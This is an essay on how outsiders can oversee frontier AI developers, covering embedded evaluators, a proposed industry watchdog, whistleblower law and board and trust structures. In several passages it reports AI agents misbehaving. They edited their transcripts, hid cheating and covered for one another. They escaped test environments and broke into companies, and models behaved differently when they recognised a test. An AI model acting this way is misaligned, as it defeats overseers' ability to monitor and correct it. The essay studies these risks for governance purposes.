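METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's early declaration to US regulators followed five days later. The declaration rested on forecasts for future models, so METR may not have changed the company's mind. Still, such an announcement must be harder to put off when outsiders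 have seen the same data.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is an odd choice because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would train to use Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they examine.

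The letter also includes requests for protection from retaliation, a time limit on redactions and direct contact with a company's board. A board could at least order a delay, while METR can only publish. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could also ask it to leave.

### OpenAI opens the door less far

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside testers employee-level access, as Anthropic had. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements for a pilot with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies deception by AI models) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside the models). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

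| Assessment | People and time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Three people, six days | Mostly one week of agents' activity, no use of the main model |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, continuing | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November | Six people, four months | Access only to agreed material, restrictions on using what employees say |
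| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November | Six weeks | Covers OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave |

Apollo's terms are the most revealing. Its team wants to know whether models might work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of what it may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but cannot ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which is useful, though the public would learn only that an answer exists.

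Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than oversight. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. METR, which will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, has more freedom and can set its own priorities within that run.

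EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo had said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers from an organisation called Nightingale had warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Nothing in the arrangement makes OpenAI wait for such a finding, whereas the Navy's rule for submarines made waiting the default.

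Even so, Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI ran the pilot, because nobody forced it to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may address part of Bak-Coleman's complaint about job offers.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a fully independent evaluator could get the wrong answer if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) notes that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed how awareness of evaluation affects a model's behaviour.

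Volkswagen deliberately designed its diesel cars to detect when they were on a test bench and run cleaner there than on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. An AI model may also behave differently in a test, even if nobody intended it to. Evaluators should likewise compare what models do in tests with what they do in ordinary work, including work inside the company. The need for this comparison is one of the best arguments for embedding evaluators there.

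Outside testers also need records that the models cannot alter. The agents at OpenAI tried to edit their transcripts, and METR has since called for companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. Until testers can trust both the tests and the records, a good result is only weak evidence that a model is safe, although a bad result is still strong evidence of danger.

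### A watchdog modelled on Wall Street's

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a permanent body to test frontier models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that deal in shares with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and reviews its penalties.

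Under Hassabis's plan, the leading developers would pay for the new body. At first, they would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board, while industry would supply most of the computing power and technical staff, SiliconANGLE reported. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

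The idea moved quickly at first. An article in Lawfare traces it from its author's proposal in April to a version from Google in June. By July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Fortune (2026) noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee this body too. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year. As of early December it does not appear to exist. Since September, developers have instead agreed to the White House accord, in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

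FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk annoying almost any of them. If five AI developers shared the cost of a new testing body equally, each would provide 20% of its budget, and while membership was voluntary, each could threaten to leave. The developers would gain further influence if they lent the body staff and computing power. A compulsory fee set by law would protect its independence much better, as would a rule that a model cannot go on sale until the body has finished its tests, though that rule would need an act of Congress.

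FINRA has not always caught the worst offenders either. FINRA's review in 2009 found that it had received several credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud, years before his arrest. Its power to punish firms is also uncertain, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision.

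But a central body could collect the fees, assign evaluators to developers and send a second team to repeat some of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. METR and Apollo cannot do this for themselves. Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few groups have the skills and many of them already have ties to the developers. Repeating a sample of the tests would be easier, provided the developers gave both teams the same access.

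## Can employees sound the alarm safely, and does it work?

Employees see things that a company may not agree to show an embedded evaluator, such as a manager shortening a test or somebody leaving a result out of the report. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic assured Congress that its normal safeguards would have prevented three incidents in which its models had misbehaved during testing. Engineers inside Anthropic could evaluate this claim, but Congressman Greg Casar (2026) replied that nobody outside could do so while the company withheld its logs.

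Employees are therefore a source of information that a developer cannot fully control. But an employee has to decide to pass on bad news, and those who do often suffer for it.

### From a quiet word to a public resignation

An employee's easiest option is to tell a manager or use the company's internal reporting channel. This can get a problem fixed before a release, but the company may do nothing, and it may now know who objects. A confidential report to a regulator keeps trade secrets from becoming public and can start an investigation, if the regulator has the power and expertise to act.

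Going to the press can make a company act within days. It also exposes the employee to dismissal and a lawsuit, and American law rarely protects employees who do it. An employee who resigns first no longer has to fear dismissal, but loses access to inside information and can only resign once.

Employees take less risk by signing a joint statement than by speaking out alone, because a company can't easily fire a thousand researchers. But the statement can include only what all of them will sign. Employees also don't always push for caution. Most own shares, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman.

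### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees brought 17% of the frauds to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of these employees came across the fraud while doing jobs that didn't involve looking for it.

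In 82% of the cases where a whistleblowing employee's name became known, the employee lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties.

Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, so their staff can often use this law. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is hard to explain without the rewards.

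Rewards also seem to deter fraud. Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies that had already faced similar state laws. They estimated that the SEC's programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12 to 22%. Jaron Wilde (2017) found that companies misreported less for at least two years after an employee accused them of financial misconduct.

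Copying this for AI would be hard because a reward is a share of a fine, and California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. Even a 30% share would be only $300,000. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by two groups that campaign for stronger protection, puts the median yearly pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000, based on self-reported figures. At that salary, the reward would equal about six and a half months' pay, and few people would risk their career for that. A tenth of the EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $150 million, but the EU offers no such reward.

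### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 the FAA paid NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, look for hazards and send out alerts. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports, and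 now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

This system was created after a crash, but it hasn't needed another one to keep going, because filing reports protects pilots whether or not aviation safety is in the news. Since pilots choose what to report, NASA can't use the number of reports to work out how common a hazard is, but it does learn about near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

AI employees would need a different kind of protection than pilots do, because they mainly fear their employer rather than the regulator. A neutral body could still collect reports from every developer, remove the names and warn the others, so no developer would have to trust a competitor to do it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, one of the groups behind the pay figures, already runs a small service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

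### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, putting nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

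That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to set up anonymous channels and to tolerate public warnings when other channels failed.

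The episode had a lasting effect on contracts and the law. SB 53 now bars developers from making agreements that stop certain employees from warning the authorities, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. American law has not adopted the request about public warnings.

The letter also didn't end disputes about retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still working there.

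### A petition that the bosses signed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing was fairly safe because Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed.

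That support made the statement less forceful. Several signatories could have slowed their own companies down, but the statement asked a government to build tools for later use and set no deadline. Still, it may have made a later slowdown easier. John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A researcher who privately wants to slow down learns from the list of signatories that colleagues at rival companies want the same, and that those colleagues also know the wish is shared.

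The statement had modest immediate effects. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to the statement, while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

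### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that could improve itself and neither was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

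Coxon's case was unusual because senior colleagues backed him while they still worked at Anthropic, not because he revealed a hidden test result or a secret plan. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were.

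Seven months earlier, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma had also posted his letter publicly when he resigned from Anthropic. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called his warning cryptic, and it covered bioterrorism and other crises as well as AI. The letter does not seem to have led Congress or Anthropic to act. Coxon's accusation was more specific, his colleagues confirmed it, and it came just after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies.

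Members of Congress reacted within days. SiliconANGLE reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. But *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) notes that a push for such a ban had begun before Coxon left. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A week after the resignation, however, none of the three main bills had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By early December, Congress had passed nothing comparable to the state laws.

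The companies moved faster. On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests they also wanted to avoid a harsher crackdown, with elections 51 days away. The promise to admit embedded evaluators dates from that day. At least Anthropic has kept it so far, and evaluators have been working there since October.

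It's hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei's essay that morning was 3,800 words long, so he may well have started it before the resignation. The July break-in and the employees' statement had also made a response more likely. Coxon probably brought forward decisions that several people were already considering, which has some value in a race, but a second researcher who resigns with the same warning will have less effect. In Rasmussen's terms, Coxon's resignation was closer to a safety campaign than to a measuring channel, because it drew enormous attention to a danger without giving anyone a new way to measure it.

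### What the law protects

Confidential reports need less public attention, and several legislatures have tried to protect them.

| | SB 53 (California) | EU law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Not passed |
| Who can report | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
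| What they can report | Violations of SB 53, or a catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU law | Violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a serious danger |
| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | The company or the authorities, and sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can block a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence.

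Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month. Directors and officers must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for any that accuse them personally. This lets bad news reach them even when a manager would prefer to hide it.

Other employees can report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. Contractors have neither protection because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. This is a serious omission because developers often hire contractors to test their models by attacking them. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in about six seconds, though a lawsuit by the employee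 could cost it much more.

In Europe, anyone can send the European Commission's AI Office an encrypted report. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains that people can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The office should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. EU law goes further than American law in protecting people who warn the public. It can protect someone who goes to the press after official channels have failed, or when the danger to the public is imminent. But it would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fired her.

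Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action on it over the next year except referral to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The protections do not appear to have become law by early December.

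### Dangerous decisions that break no law

The largest gap is that a developer can legally take a serious risk. One lawsuit accuses OpenAI of compressing months of testing into a week for GPT-4o. Doing that violates no American safety law unless the company had promised not to. Anthropic also broke no law when it withdrew its promise to pause.

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had noticed in June 2026 that agents could escape the company's test environment, and had told California's Attorney General. SB 53 would protect her only if her job involved such risks and she had reasonable cause to expect what the law defines as a catastrophe. The actual break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of that definition. A court might accept that a worse escape was foreseeable, but few people would risk their jobs on that. Even if she were right, the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the Attorney General has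 a clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would help her more. It covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to drop the words "any failure to appropriately respond to", because an employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that it was appropriate and the employee therefore had no protection.

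Securities law partly fills the gap. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an employee who believes the company has misled shareholders about safety can report it to the SEC, with federal protection and a possible reward. But if a company openly adopts low safety standards and keeps to them, it has not misled shareholders, so its employees have nothing illegal to report.

### Shares, secrets and visas

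An employee fired in retaliation can lose valuable shares as well as her salary. Gitau and colleagues estimate that shares make up 44 to 57% of an Anthropic engineer's pay. The federal bill would give a wrongly dismissed employee twice her lost pay, but courts disagree about whether shares she had not yet received count as pay. If they don't, and shares make up half of her $557,000 annual pay, doubling a year's lost salary would give her $557,000, no more than she would have earned by staying silent. She could also lose grants due in later years, unless a court restored her job.

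Employees on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and the bill has no specific protection for them. It also doesn't cover people like METR's evaluators, who see a developer's internal systems but work for another organization.

Confidentiality agreements can silence employees even when no court would enforce them, because an employee has to be confident about the law before risking a breach. The SEC's rules forbid companies from doing anything to impede reports to the agency, and Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI. Federal law also protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law, so it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

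Companies have real secrets to protect, and a public account of a dangerous model could help rivals build it or criminals misuse it. This is a good reason to prefer confidential reports, but whoever receives them should have the power to act, since employees would otherwise have no effective way to raise concerns.

### False alarms

More protection will bring more mistaken reports and some made for revenge, and someone has to read them all. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. California's Attorney General would also need staff who could judge whether a researcher's worry about a model's hidden abilities was sensible, and researchers at the same company often disagree about that.

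Higher rewards do not seem to produce many more weak claims. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied False Claims Act cases and found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and that a larger share of them ended in a settlement. Those whistleblowers could usually point to false invoices, though. A warning about AI may be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong, so the law has to protect employees who raise reasonable concerns even if they are mistaken. SB 53 mostly does this by requiring only "reasonable cause". But it also lets an employee use an anonymous internal channel in good faith on weaker grounds, and she may have no protection under SB 53 if her name leaks.

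Starting in January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of these reports. Until the first one appears, outsiders can't tell how many employees, if any, have used the law.

### Fewer witnesses

This channel also depends on how many people know about a dangerous decision. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With ten people it falls to 18%, and with three to 6%. In reality people influence one another, as Coxon's colleagues showed, but a report still becomes much less likely as the number of witnesses shrinks.

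AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. A project that once needed a large team may soon need only a few managers and several thousand agents, which would leave fewer people to witness a problem. Secrecy also reduces the number of witnesses, since developers restrict their most sensitive work to small groups. Employees can only report what they notice, and OpenAI's agents had used their message boards for about two months before the break-in.

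AI agents could in principle report problems themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to alert outsiders when it found evidence of fraud at a fictional company. But an agent can misread a situation, and because its developer controls its training, it is much less independent than an employee who can resign. Agents may also cover for one another, as OpenAI's did when they tried to hide their cheating.

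## Can boards and investors restrain AI companies?

A developer's directors can do more with an employee's warning than an evaluator can, because they can forbid a release or fire the chief executive. Whether they would do so depends on who chose them, what they own and how much they know.

### Who can overrule a chief executive?

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, so anyone with most of the votes can replace a board that opposes them. At some AI companies a non-profit or a trust has that power instead. A large shareholder without a majority can campaign for new directors or sell its shares. Lenders can demand their money back if a company breaks the terms of a loan, but those terms usually concern its finances. Judges can block a decision that breaches the directors' duties, though they rarely overrule an honest business decision.

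OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

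This duty is easy to meet, and few people can enforce it. Directors meet it if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and strike a balance that some sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, not members of the public, and in a listed company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November 2026, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares, so a few rich investors could bring a case. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

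A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI, which was one in Nevada, dropped the status in 2024 without announcing it. CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

### Four days without Altman

In 2023 a non-profit's board controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. On 17 November, four of the six directors fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody had the legal power to overrule them. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

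Altman returned four days after the board removed him, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The episode shows that the right to fire a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff and the computing power can leave with him. It doesn't show what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous model, because an independent review found that the directors had acted over a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety.

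The directors explained themselves badly and might have kept more support if they had published a documented reason. They may not have had the information to do so. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so it could not tell how well those processes worked.

### What two attorneys general asked for

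OpenAI later wanted to give its investors ordinary shares, which it could do only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, did not object. In October 2025, after long negotiations with both, it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors.

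The agreed terms go further than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI made these promises to public officials, so somebody other than a shareholder can hold it to them. (When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, though, it relied on more general laws.)

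Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's own stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a halt that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost it $1.3 billion. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who can attend meetings of the company's board but cannot vote.

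An internal group at OpenAI assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to limit the influence of financial interests by giving power over its board to people with no money invested in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. The trustees hold no Anthropic shares, according to Anthropic (2026), and they choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The trust owns a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors.

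The trustees advise managers and choose directors. They do not run the company or set its strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic must warn the trustees before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning gives the trust time to act through its directors.

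The trust has been slow to use its main power, the right to elect most of the board. It gained that right in November 2024 under the company's charter, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Its directors became a majority only in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and loops noted that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left the board split between the trust's three directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

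Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, remains. Christiano, another of the five, later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the trust had a vacancy in August because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company beforehand, but a trustee who might want a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

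Anthropic can change the trust's powers with the consent of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. As a failsafe, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change them without the trustees' consent. When loops wrote in October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders did not know how large that majority had to be. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's stock offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

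### What the stock offering changed

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, some of its investors could elect one director. The offering replaced this arrangement with a new Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders and the trust can therefore choose the whole board together.

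Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of its founders for 90 days. After that, shareholders will elect only about a third of the board each year, which slows a hostile takeover. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* compares this arrangement to the US Senate.

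The largest outside investors have even less say. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after its IPO and Google owned 13.4%, but their shares have no vote on general matters (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to hurry, but also from those who want it to slow down. If the founders want to go too fast, only the trust's directors can stop them. The founders also have a small say in who the trustees are. The trust must tell the board's nominating committee before it appoints a trustee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees but exempts companies that a single group controls.

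### Has either body stopped a model?

There is no public record of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust halting or delaying a release. They may have influenced decisions privately, and a chief executive who expects a veto may never propose the riskiest release. But executives announced the publicly known delays, including Anthropic's postponement of its next training run. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on such questions.

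Most other American frontier developers have no comparable structure.

| Developer | Who can elect most of the directors | Anyone outside the company's board and management who can halt a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of Alphabet's votes | Nobody |
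| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody |

DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because of the risks of powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive can replace any director who tries to dismiss him. This makes the board a weak restraint, but it also means that Zuckerberg or Musk could slow AI development without risking his job. A founder with that much control can impose caution more easily than any trust could. However, the board can't protect the public if he doesn't want caution or changes his mind.

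### Boeing's directors and the duty to look

Delaware judges have given ordinary directors some reason to pay attention to safety. Under a rule from 1996, directors breach their duty to the company if they make no honest effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or if they consciously ignore its warnings.

After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Boeing's shareholders used this rule to sue the directors on the company's behalf. In September 2021 a judge, Morgan Zurn, let the case proceed because the shareholders had argued convincingly enough that the board had no committee for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly and had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The shareholders also alleged that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem and had not investigated whether the plane was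 safe.

Two months later the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid, so no director lost money, and the payment went to Boeing, not to the families of the dead. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

In Rasmussen's terms, the rule punishes directors who have no measuring channel at all, which is one reason for a developer's board to have a safety committee. Anthropic's committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September also calls for an independent board committee, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

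But a board can satisfy the rule with a poor committee, because a shareholder has to show bad faith, not just bad judgement. Delaware's judges also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. In 2009 they dismissed most of a similar suit in which shareholders accused Citigroup's directors of ignoring the danger of subprime mortgages. Boeing's planes had to meet detailed federal safety rules, but few such rules exist for AI, so a judge might treat a reckless but legal release as a business risk. SB 53 narrows this gap a little, since a developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks the law.

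The rule applies only to companies incorporated in Delaware. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company bar shareholders who own less than 3% of it from bringing suits of this kind.

### Investors push in both directions

Investors most often push developers to grow. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but half the sum depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore faced a deadline while two attorneys general were still deciding which safety terms to demand. The chipmaker AMD has promised to buy another $2.5 billion of Anthropic's shares, but only as Anthropic receives AMD's chips and puts them to use.

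Cash reserves have the opposite effect. On 30 September Anthropic had commitments of about $70.7 billion falling due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Without other funds, a company in that position could hardly afford a bad quarter. But Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale. That would be enough to cover the year's commitments, making a six-week delay much easier to bear.

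Some of Anthropic's new shareholders are also its suppliers. Broadcom, for example, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic shares, and it also supplies the company with equipment and offers it loans. Broadcom's contracts give it rights that its non-voting shares do not, though Zinner adds that this does not show that any supplier has used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

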